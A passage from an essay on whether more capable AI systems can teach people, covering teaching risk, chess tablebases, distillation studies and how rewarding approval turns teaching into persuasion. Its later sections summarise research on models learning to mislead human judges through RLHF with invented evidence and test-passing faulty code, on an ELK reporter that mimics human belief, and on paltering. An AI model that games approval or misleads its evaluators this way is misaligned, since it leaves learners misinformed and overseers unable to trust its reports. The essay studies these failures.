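Here w is the list of weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and A turns the full list of features into what the learner sees. If Av = 0, the learner can't see the change v, so ρ is the most that an unseen change of size 1 can alter the value. In the example, only king safety can change without the learner seeing it, so the risk is 0.8. Once the teacher has taught king safety, the risk drops to 0. It would also be 0 for a learner who saw material and king safety but not the move count, because the value doesn't depend on the move count.

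The risk limits how much worse than the teacher a learner can do:

$$|V_{\text{teacher}}-V_{\text{learner}}|<\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)}+\rho(A;w)\cdot d$$

V is the total value the teacher or learner achieves over time, with later moments counting for less. The learner matches the teacher to within ε on the features it can see. The factor σ(A) measures how much the learner's view shrinks visible differences, and is 1 in this example. The quantity d is the largest possible difference in features between two ways of playing. If ε is 0.1 and d is 10, the learner could fall short of the teacher by up to 8.1 before learning about king safety, and by up to 0.1 afterwards. This is a worst case, and a learner might do well by luck, but copying everything visible almost perfectly doesn't guarantee good play.

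An expert's best behavior can also be a poor demonstration. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five squares worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner who notices only the middle one. An expert would go right and move back and forth between the two best squares, but this learner couldn't distinguish that from going left and moving between the two worst. Moving between the middle square and the one worth 0.5 is a safer demonstration, because at worst the learner would then move between the middle square and the one worth −0.5.

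Haug and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, if a learner's teaching risk is above zero, no weighting of the features it sees will make the expert's best behaviour look best to it. This result would explain why a grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's plans "not natural". It also means a learner's doubts are weak evidence against a lesson when the gap is large.

The model understates how hard it is to teach a new feature. Its teacher knows exactly what the learner can see and adds the feature in one step, as an engineer might add a sensor to a self-driving car. A person needs many lessons to learn to judge king safety in chess, and when only a machine has a concept, the whole difficulty may lie in teaching people the feature they are missing.

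### When there is no short rule

A chess endgame tablebase gives the correct result and perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left, but not the reasons for the moves. Programs build it by working backwards from every checkmate. A position is won if some move leads to one that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. Tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves.

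People have learned from chess tablebases, up to a point. In the late 1970s, the American champion Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook while a tablebase built by the computer scientist Ken Thompson defended. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but Browne couldn't win within the 50 that the rules allow. After studying the ending, he tried again from another position that was 31 moves from a win, and captured the rook on move 50, 19 moves later than necessary.

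Attempts to turn such tables into rules ran into the same difficulty. According to Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, early researchers trained decision trees to predict how long a win would take, but the trees were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them. Another project limited each definition to about seven clauses, roughly the number of items people were thought to hold in short-term memory. It covered only the simplest endgame positions, those at most one step from the end.

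Some knowledge can't be shortened. A table that records "win" or "no win" for 1,000 positions takes 1,000 bits to write out. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than 1%. Chess tables do compress, because chess is far more regular than a randomly chosen table, but the compressed version may still be more than a person can remember.

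Good play can often be described briefly even when perfect play can't. Chess beginners learn a simple method for checkmating a lone king with a king and rook. It always works, though it rarely takes the fewest possible moves. As AI systems improve, people may therefore learn a smaller share of the systems' knowledge but still learn more than they do now.

### True explanations that do harm

Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI research in Britain, proposed in 1988 that a learning program should have to pass on what it learns. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes his three levels of learner. A weak learner uses data to get better at its task. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner communicates it so that people can use it themselves. The endgame decision trees were strong because they were explicit, but not ultra-strong,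 because experts couldn't follow them.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tested Michie's criterion by comparing people who learned from examples alone with people who also got explanations. They used a disguised version of noughts and crosses in which players claim territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

Each person first chose moves in 15 positions, five of which could be won in one move, five in two and five in three. During training, they chose between two moves in each of nine positions and then saw which was right. One group also got text and pictures based on rules that a program had learned. Everyone then chose moves in rotated or flipped versions of the first 15 positions.

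The rules use pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. A player wins in one move by completing a line. A player wins in two by making a move that gives them two pairs, only one of which the opponent can block, and leaves the opponent with no pairs. A player wins in three by making a single pair that the opponent must block, choosing it so that the two-move rule applies after the block.

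Ai, Muggleton and colleagues proposed that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window" with two limits. One concerns how many rules of that form a learner would have to choose among:

$$\text{number of possible rules}=m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

Here n is the number of clauses in the explanation, m the number of templates a clause can follow, p the number of terms available and j the number of conditions in each clause. With four templates, five terms and two conditions, a clause can take 4 × 5³ = 500 forms. A two-clause explanation, like the program's rule for winning in two, is one of 250,000 possibilities. A five-clause explanation, like its rule for winning in three, is one of about 31 trillion. If the number of possibilities exceeds what a group of people can handle, the explanation should leave them worse off.

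The other limit is on the effort of applying the rule, estimated as the number of symbols a person has to keep in mind. A single move in noughts and crosses scores 34 on this scale. An explanation should help only if applying it takes less effort than solving the problem from the basic rules. Counting pairs meets this condition because it saves the player from checking every possible reply.

The results supported both limits. Explanations within the window led to significantly better play than learning alone, and explanations outside it led to significantly worse play. The harmful explanations came from a program that had learned to win the game. They were correct, so a teacher that checked only for correctness would have approved them.

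This is direct evidence that too much complexity can harm human learners, but it comes from a game that most adults can master. It doesn't show where the limit lies for experts, who can treat a familiar group of ideas as a single item. The limit may also depend on the learner. In the faulty-circuits study by Ai, Langer and colleagues, the experts' short explanations helped only people who had started well. These people scored about one standard deviation higher on the circuits than similar people who got no explanations (d = 1.08). If this exploratory result holds, an explanation that helps one learner can be useless to another who is further behind.

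### When the teacher misjudges the learner

A teacher can know a short, correct rule and still explain it at the wrong level, because people who know a subject well often forget what it was like not to know it. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 21 language models. They gave the models about 4,200 exam questions with the correct answers, asked how hard students would find each question, and compared the models' judgements with real students' results. The questions came from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the reading and maths parts of the SAT, a US college entrance exam.

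Each model's score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the questions in exactly the same order as the students' results do, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The last column averages each model's judgements over several prompts, including some to act as a weak, average or strong student.

| Model | Questions it answered correctly | Match with real difficulty | Match when averaged over prompts |
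|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 43% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 0.34 | 0.47 |

The weakest models were the worst judges, so knowing the subject helps up to a point. Beyond GPT-4.1's level, getting better at answering the questions brought no improvement in judging them. These results don't show that stronger models are worse judges, because GPT-5 had the best score of all 21 models on the medical exam (0.36). Much of its shortfall against GPT-4.1 came from SAT maths, where it scored 0.25 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.48.

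The models also couldn't imitate a struggling student. When they were told to answer as a weak student would, their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. On 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest, more than nine in ten models gave the right answer, so the models' own mistakes were a poor guide to where students go wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues think that averaging over the prompts helped because it cancelled out noise, not because the models successfully imitated students.

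Human experts also have trouble judging how hard questions will be for students. Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, asked three professors to estimate how many students would get true-or-false questions about machine learning right. The professors had limited success in telling easy questions from hard ones, and Gemini 2.5 did better. The best results came from a method trained on 42 questions with known student results to predict difficulty from how uncertain language models were when answering.

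A little data about real learners can make up for some of what a teacher doesn't know about them. Li, Chen and colleagues gave their models no examples of students' mistakes, so their study measured what models assume about learners by default. No past exam results exist for knowledge that no person has yet, so a teacher would have to try its lessons on a few people first.

### What happens when the learners are machines

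Researchers can study the capability gap more directly when the learner is a model, because they can train copies of the same student with different teachers. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) did this with distillation. Two teachers, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion, wrote solutions to maths problems from a set of 7,500. The researchers kept only the problems that both teachers solved, and trained students of various sizes on the solutions. The table gives the students' average scores on five maths tests.

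| Student (Qwen2.5) | Taught by the small model | Taught by the large model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.4 | 16.9 | −3.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 33.0 | 32.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.7 | +0.3 |
| 7 billion | 42.3 | 48.9 | +6.6 |
| 14 billion | 49.9 | 52.9 | +3.0 |
| 32 billion | 53.0 | 59.5 | +6.5 |

The smallest students learned more from the small teacher, and the larger ones learned more from the large teacher. Solution length had a similar effect. Compared with short solutions, long ones lowered the smallest student's score by 4.7 points and raised the largest student's by 13.7. Students specialised in maths coped better with both long solutions and the large teacher than general models of the same size. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students struggle partly because they know too little of the subject, which is the problem that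 teaching risk describes.

Mixing solutions from the two teachers worked better than using either alone. When a fifth of the training solutions came from the large teacher and the rest from the small one, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.8, about six points more than with a single teacher.

But these comparisons leave out how well the students did before they were trained on the teachers' solutions. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the experiment and found that most students got worse after this training. Many of the differences in the table may therefore show which teacher did less damage. The students had already been trained a lot in maths, and copying the teachers' solutions may have disrupted what they had learned.

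Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and let each teacher teach with every problem it could solve. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, training helped the students on 11 tasks. On eight of those, small students showed signs of learning better from the weaker teacher. But where one teacher was much better than the other at the task, the better teacher's students did at least as well as the other's. Most results came from single training runs with only about 100 test questions per task, so the count of eight is rough.

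On two tasks where the stronger teacher was well ahead, it had solved more problems and so supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct examples. When Kajitsuka and colleagues gave both groups of students the same problems, most of the advantage disappeared. There was little sign that the stronger teacher explained any given problem better.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found a formula for how much a student gains from a better teacher. They trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and measured each one's loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. The student's loss, $L_S$, fits

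$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would reach by learning from text without a teacher, $N_S$ is the student's size and $D_S$ is how much text it trains on. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. As the teacher improves, the first term falls, but the rest of the formula, which measures how badly the student imitates the teacher, rises.

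Suppose a student's loss is its teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. With invented numbers, a teacher with a loss of 2.6 and a penalty of 0.10 produces a student with a loss of 2.70. A better teacher, with a loss of 2.4 and a penalty of 0.20, produces a better student, at 2.60. If a third teacher has a loss of 2.2 but the penalty grows to 0.45, its student has a loss of 2.65, which is worse than the second student's. Bigger students and longer training reduce the penalty, so the best teacher for a student gets stronger as the student does. According to Busbridge and colleagues, the relevant gap is the difference in how well the teacher and student can learn, and size is only one part of that.

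### Intermediate teachers and better messages

If the gap is too wide, a teacher of intermediate ability might bridge it. In earlier work on image recognition, a medium-sized "teacher assistant" learned from the large model and then taught the small one. The drawback is that the student never learns directly from the best teacher, as Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap via Spherical Knowledge Disitllation*.

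Large networks tend to be overconfident, and training small ones to match that confidence wastes effort. Guo and colleagues kept the large teacher but removed differences in overall confidence from the training signal. A small network taught by a much larger one then reached 73.0% accuracy on a standard image test, close to the 73.3% of a network almost twice its size, so part of the student's apparent limit had come from the training signal.

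In *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a student model with 0.5 billion parameters using two teachers in turn. The weaker teacher, with 3 billion parameters, taught the easier half of a set of primary-school maths problems, then the stronger one, with 7 billion, taught the harder half. Before training, the student solved 41.4% of the test problems.

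| How the student learned | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Weaker teacher only | 44.9% |
| Stronger teacher only | 44.6% |
| Weaker then stronger teacher, problems in random order | 46.0% |
| Weaker teacher on easy problems, then stronger on hard ones | 48.5% |

Most of the gain disappeared when Cao and colleagues reversed the order of either the teachers or the problems. In a separate comparison, the stronger teacher was best for hard problems but not for easy ones, where its solutions were slightly harder for the student to imitate. The differences were only a few points, but they appeared on four sets of problems and with students from two model families.

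No sequence of teachers can pass on an advantage that comes from information the student doesn't have. In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model hints that its student never saw. The student improved at first and then got worse, because it was learning to imitate conclusions it had no way to reach. Part of a measured capability gap can come from advantages that teaching can't pass on, such as extra information or a chess engine's computing power.

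### How far this carries over to people

The general pattern probably applies to people. Some teachers are too weak to help a given learner, and others may be too advanced to follow. Go professionals gained nothing from Crazy Stone, a program weaker than they were, but improved with superhuman programs. So the best teacher for them was stronger than any human, and nobody has shown that an even stronger program would have taught them less.

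The numbers from small models don't carry over to people. Training adjusts a small model to imitate every word it is given, including steps it can't follow. Li, Yue and colleagues found that this training mostly changed how often the student models used words like "wait" and "but", so some had picked up the style of careful reasoning more than the substance. A person can also pick up a style, but can skip a confusing passage or ask about it. People also have far more general knowledge than a model with half a billion parameters, but they won't sit through thousands of worked solutions.

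Teaching in stages seems to help people too. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues describe how a sequence of machine-learned explanations, from *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), helped people rediscover merge sort, a standard way of putting a list in order. But merge sort was already known, so people could design the stages. For an idea in M minus H, the AI would have to work out which intermediate ideas people need.

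### Whether a stronger teacher can simplify better

A more capable AI could give any lesson that a weaker one could, and some that the weaker one couldn't. If it always chose the best lesson for its learner, becoming more capable would never make it a worse teacher. It might also find a simpler way to explain the same idea. Much of the Riemann proof's length, for example, turned out to come from the way it was written. A stronger teacher might also find a better rule of thumb for an endgame, or notice which concept a student is missing.

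A model that can give the best lesson may not give it, though. When told to act as a weak student, GPT-5 didn't write the wrong answers such a student would give, though it presumably could have. Fable 5 averaged only 3% on Press and Golubev's chess explanations when they simply prompted it, and studies disagree on whether larger models explain their own reasoning more faithfully. The argument for stronger teachers is sound about what they could do, but the evidence so far suggests that skill at a subject doesn't by itself make them teach it as well as they could.

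To settle this question, researchers would need to vary the teacher's strength while keeping the learners' ability the same. They could randomly assign chess players of similar ability to AI tutors of three strengths, all well above the players' level. Each tutor would first teach an idea that all three know, then the most valuable idea it could find on its own. Every player would get the same number of examples, so that a stronger tutor couldn't do better just by supplying more. The players would take a transfer test a few weeks later.

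If players learned the shared idea better from stronger tutors, that would support the view that capability helps a teacher simplify. If they learned it worse, the stronger tutors would probably be misjudging their students, since the idea was the same. Players might also do well on the shared idea but badly on the ideas the strongest tutor chose for itself. The researchers could then teach some players the underlying concepts first. If this helped, it would mean those players had lacked the concepts. If it didn't, it would be more likely that the ideas have no form short enough for a person to use.

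## How teaching can turn into persuasion

A more capable AI could give better lessons, but whether it does depends partly on what its developers reward. Approval is the easiest thing to reward. Developers can ask people whether an answer looks right, or which of two explanations they prefer, and train the model to produce more of what people approve of. This has been a standard part of training chatbots. But learners approve of a lesson that convinced them of something false as readily as one that convinced them of something true, so both lessons earn the same reward.

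### Rewarding agreement instead of ability

In an invented example, a tutor can explain the chess move h3 in two ways. One explanation, about a pawn storm, is familiar but false, and the other, about an escape square, is true. The tutor gives each explanation to 100 club players, asks whether it convinced them, and then has them solve new positions without help. Players who get no lesson solve half of the positions.

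| Explanation | Players it convinces | New positions solved without help |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn storm (false) | 90% | 40% |
| Escape square (true) | 70% | 75% |

If developers reward the tutor for convincing players, it will learn to talk about pawn storms, which leaves players worse off than having no lesson. It will learn to talk about the escape square if the reward depends instead on what players can do afterwards. Neither outcome requires the tutor to intend to deceive, because training makes whichever explanation earns more reward more common.

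The table assumes that nobody sees through the false explanation. If a fraction d of the players it would have convinced spot the flaw, it convinces only 0.9(1 − d) of them, and it still earns more than the true explanation when

$$0.9(1-d)>0.7,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad d<0.22$$

Players therefore push the tutor towards the truth if they catch more than 22% of the false explanations, and away from it if they catch fewer.

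A wide capability gap makes d smaller, because a player needs the kind of knowledge the lesson is supposed to provide to see that a pawn storm would expose White's own king. The gap can also make the true explanation less convincing, since an idea that only the machine has may sound wrong even to an expert. If the true explanation convinced only half of the players, they would have to catch 44% of the false ones to keep the tutor honest.

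Rewarding a teacher only for the learner's ability also has a flaw, because the teacher may use false labels to teach a true rule. But unlike a reward for agreement, it penalises a lesson that leaves the learner less able than before.

### Reporting what the model knows or what a person would think

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related problem with a thought experiment. An AI protects a diamond by operating a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to follow. The AI can predict what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. Its owners want to ask it whether the diamond is really there, so they add a component called a reporter, which answers questions using the AI's internal activity. They train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer.

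The owners hope to get a "direct translator", which puts what the AI knows into human terms. They could instead get a "human simulator", which answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond is there | "There" | "There" |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | It is gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
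| A thief takes it and makes the camera show a false image | It is there | "Gone" | "There" |

People can confidently label only cases like the top two, where both reporters give the same answers. The reporters therefore have the same training error, and more examples of the same kind won't separate them. Wrong labels favor the human simulator, because it repeats the person's mistake and incurs no error, while the direct translator's correct answer is counted as wrong.

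A chess tutor trained on positions that grandmasters have explained could go wrong in the same way. It might learn to write what a grandmaster would say instead of describing its own reasons, and the training positions wouldn't show the difference.

Christiano and colleagues consider having AI assistants help people understand more of the world, so that people could correctly label harder cases. They object that an AI may pick up knowledge during training far more easily than anyone can explain it. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might be much easier to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Some cases could then always remain beyond people's understanding.

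They want a method that works even in the worst case, so their objection shows only that this approach could fail. They also find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would be honest, since translating what the AI already knows may be the most natural way to answer. Other fixes have run into counterexamples too. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, but a human simulator could earn that reward by picking at random among the stories that fit the video.

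### What training on approval did to small models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this kind of training affects the people who judge a model's answers. The study used two language models of 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it in two ways, once with rewards from a program that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and once with rewards from a program that imitated chatbot users' general preferences. The other model wrote computer programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests. This reward stood in for human approval, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

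People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
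| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more accurate. In the first case, people ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

The reading model had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers, and to support them with selected quotations or convincing invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, so the judges relied more on running tests, and faulty programs often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges were still careful, using their full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the programs than before.

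When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval, rather than training in general, caused the problem. The models are tiny by current standards and the judges had little time, so we can infer little about current systems from the percentages. The judges were also checking answers rather than trying to learn from them. But nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, so the experiment is good evidence that rewarding approval can produce persuasion by accident.

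### Facts that persuade

Persuasion also becomes hard to recognise when it consists mostly of facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults took part in an experiment in which 19 language models tried to change people's minds in conversations about 707 political issues. Of eight strategies, supplying facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point.

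A model that persuades by presenting a lot of evidence looks much like a good teacher, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that the evidence was often less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also had some open models give whichever reply a program predicted would be most persuasive. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

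The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of claims affected persuasion, and false ones had no extra effect. Rewarding a model for persuasion therefore gives it little incentive to lie, but no incentive to be accurate either. The false claims may appear because a model that has to produce many claims in a short conversation runs out of true ones.

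The study measured attitudes rather than knowledge, because political opinions often have no correct answer. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the original change in their attitudes remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has since become more persuasive than experts in written conversation. The human competitors included four world champion debaters.

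### When people cannot check the answer

Learners often have to judge an explanation without being able to solve the problem themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) recreated this situation with 125 high-school graduates and problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and decided which to accept. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

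| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| The AI's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

A purely persuasive explanation would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, leaving the difference unchanged. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and written reasoning persuade without informing, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The difference grew with every kind of explanation, and as much with the AI's reasoning as with arguments on both sides. With only 25 people per group, chance could also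 explain much of the variation. The study does show that people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, whatever came with them.

Explanations seem to help more when readers can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the reasoning test for American law schools. Explanations written by a language model raised agreement with the AI's correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. They also helped people recover from 47.5% of its mistakes, up from 27.5%, though that still left more than half. An LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text, whereas a physics problem requires knowledge that the reader may not have.

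AI arguments can sway people even on subjects they know. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, had people rate the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions from 1 to 5. When GPT-4o argued for a wrong answer, that answer's average rating rose by almost half a point. When it argued against a right answer, the rating fell by more than a point. Such arguments need not contain anything false. A dropped glass will probably break, but someone arguing that it will bounce could truthfully point out that it might if it landed on a trampoline. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) uses an existing term, "adversarial helpfulness", for explanations that make wrong answers look right.

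### Why feeling taught is a poor guide

People are bad at judging how well they understand an explanation. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments from 2002 in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this with everyday objects such as zips and can openers. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the mechanisms.

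People often think they understand how things work better than they do, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. They found it was stronger for how things work than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One reason, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, is that people who understand something at one level assume they also understand the level beneath it. For example, someone who knows what a zip does may feel they know how it works.

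Access to a knowledgeable source can strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) cites an experiment in which people were told that scientists understood a phenomenon well. They then reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. People who look up explanations online also mistake access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answer test questions with AI help overestimate what they know. A mathematician could make the same mistake about a theorem that an AI has proved.

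Messeri and Crockett fear that AI could lead scientists to "produce more but understand less", and think that more accurate AI won't fix this because people would trust it even more. Their article is an argument rather than an experiment, and the studies they cite for this point mostly tested the public and students, not scientists working in their own field. Scientists can also discover that they have misunderstood something, for example by trying to use it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake an authority's shallow explanation for a deep one, which is a particular risk with an AI known for outperforming experts.

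Participants in the entrance-exam study also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided arguments got the most favourable ratings, at 83%, even though a different model had written them after the AI had answered. The AI's own written reasoning got the fewest, at 57%. When people found that reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly, compared with 67% when they found it unhelpful.

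Good teaching can make people less confident. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a rule about numbers by looking at examples. The rule was that the numbers were even. If someone guesses "multiples of four", a chatbot that supplies 4, 8 and 12 supports the guess, while random even numbers, such as 2, 10 and 16, soon refute it. A chatbot told to confirm people's guesses raised their confidence by 9.5 points on average, and an ordinary one raised it by 5.4 points. Random examples lowered confidence by 56.8 points, but people who saw them were more likely to discover the rule than people who used either chatbot. A tutor rewarded for making learners feel confident would have avoided random examples.

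### Would it have worked if it were false?

Good teachers also use rhetoric, simplification and trust. Chess books count a queen as nine points, which is useful but not strictly true. Pupils have to take most of what they learn on trust, because nobody has time to check everything. An expert may not take a surprising truth seriously until someone argues for it skilfully. An AI forbidden to use any of these methods would be a poor teacher, so we can't distinguish persuasion from teaching by whether they are used.

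The definition of persuasion suggests a better test, asking whether the explanation would have worked as well if its conclusion were false. A confident tone would work just as well, but a vivid description that gets a student to play out the back-row checkmate would not. The nine-point rule also passes, since a student using a badly wrong scale would keep making bad trades and losing. Trust in a source is justified when it depends on the source's record. An engine's wins are good evidence for its moves, but not for another system's commentary on them.

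In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered two-choice quiz questions for money while Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for the right answer and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one.

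Claude's arguments for right answers had some advantage over its arguments for wrong ones, probably because people already knew many of the answers. The gain from the former equalled about 41% of the answers people got wrong when working alone, and the loss from the latter equalled about 22% of those they got right. The loss was still slightly larger in points, because people working alone got only about 30% of the questions wrong, which left fewer answers to correct than to spoil. As the quiz went on, people also became more resistant to arguments for wrong answers, but not clearly more resistant to arguments for right ones. A learner who knows nothing about the subject would have neither the prior knowledge nor this growing resistance as a defence.

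Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found no advantage on average for arguing against conspiracy theories over arguing for them. Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to fact-checking. Arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. People rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and said they had learned more from them. But large shifts were more common when the AI argued against the theory, with 16% of people moving by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

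The researchers then told an ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, but arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model refused or ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it was still 64% as persuasive as before, partly because it presented true facts in a misleading way, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. A check for falsehood therefore has to consider the whole explanation, because checking each sentence separately could miss paltering, just as checking every label would miss a teacher who misleads by choosing which true examples to show.

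In mathematics, a theorem couldn't have been false, so the question becomes whether the same explanation would also support a similar statement that is false. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem fails if the numbers can be zero, so an explanation of it that never uses the fact that they are not zero can't be right, however convincing it sounds.

The answer also depends on the learner. A beginner who can't follow the back-row checkmate has to take the tutor's explanation about the escape square on trust, and would have accepted one about a pawn storm just as easily.

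## Training a model to teach

Researchers have tried four training signals as alternatives to human approval of an explanation: how well a learner performs afterwards, how easily a weaker system can check the explanation, whether the explanation matches what drove the model's answer, and whether the teacher has worked out what the learner misunderstands. A model can game each of these signals. In most of the experiments, the learners were also models.

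### Rewarding what the learner can do

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) compare learning from a model to studying a university's admissions. An applicant reads past applications and decisions and tries to predict future decisions. Good explanations of the past decisions would make those predictions more accurate. Pruthi and colleagues measure simulatability by training a student model on a teacher model's past answers. They value explanations by how much they improve the student's accuracy on new cases.

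The student sees the explanations only during training, because they could give away the answers during the test. For example, a teacher that sorts film reviews could highlight the first word of every negative review and the second word of every positive one. A student that saw the highlights would get every answer right without learning anything about reviews. Some earlier systems have learned to leak answers, for example by highlighting only punctuation. Hiding the explanations during the test makes it a transfer test, although the student has to match the teacher's answers even when they are wrong.

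Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, turned this test into a training signal. Their explainer highlights parts of the input, and training adjusts its settings φ to help the student as much as possible:

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x),\,T(x)\big)\big]$$

Here T(x) is the teacher's answer to a new case x, S is the student's answer, and θ*(φ) is what the student has learned from explanations made with settings φ. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the two answers match. As in machine teaching, one optimisation is nested inside another. Retraining the student for every adjustment would take too long, so Fernandes and colleagues alternate between small updates to the student and to the explainer.

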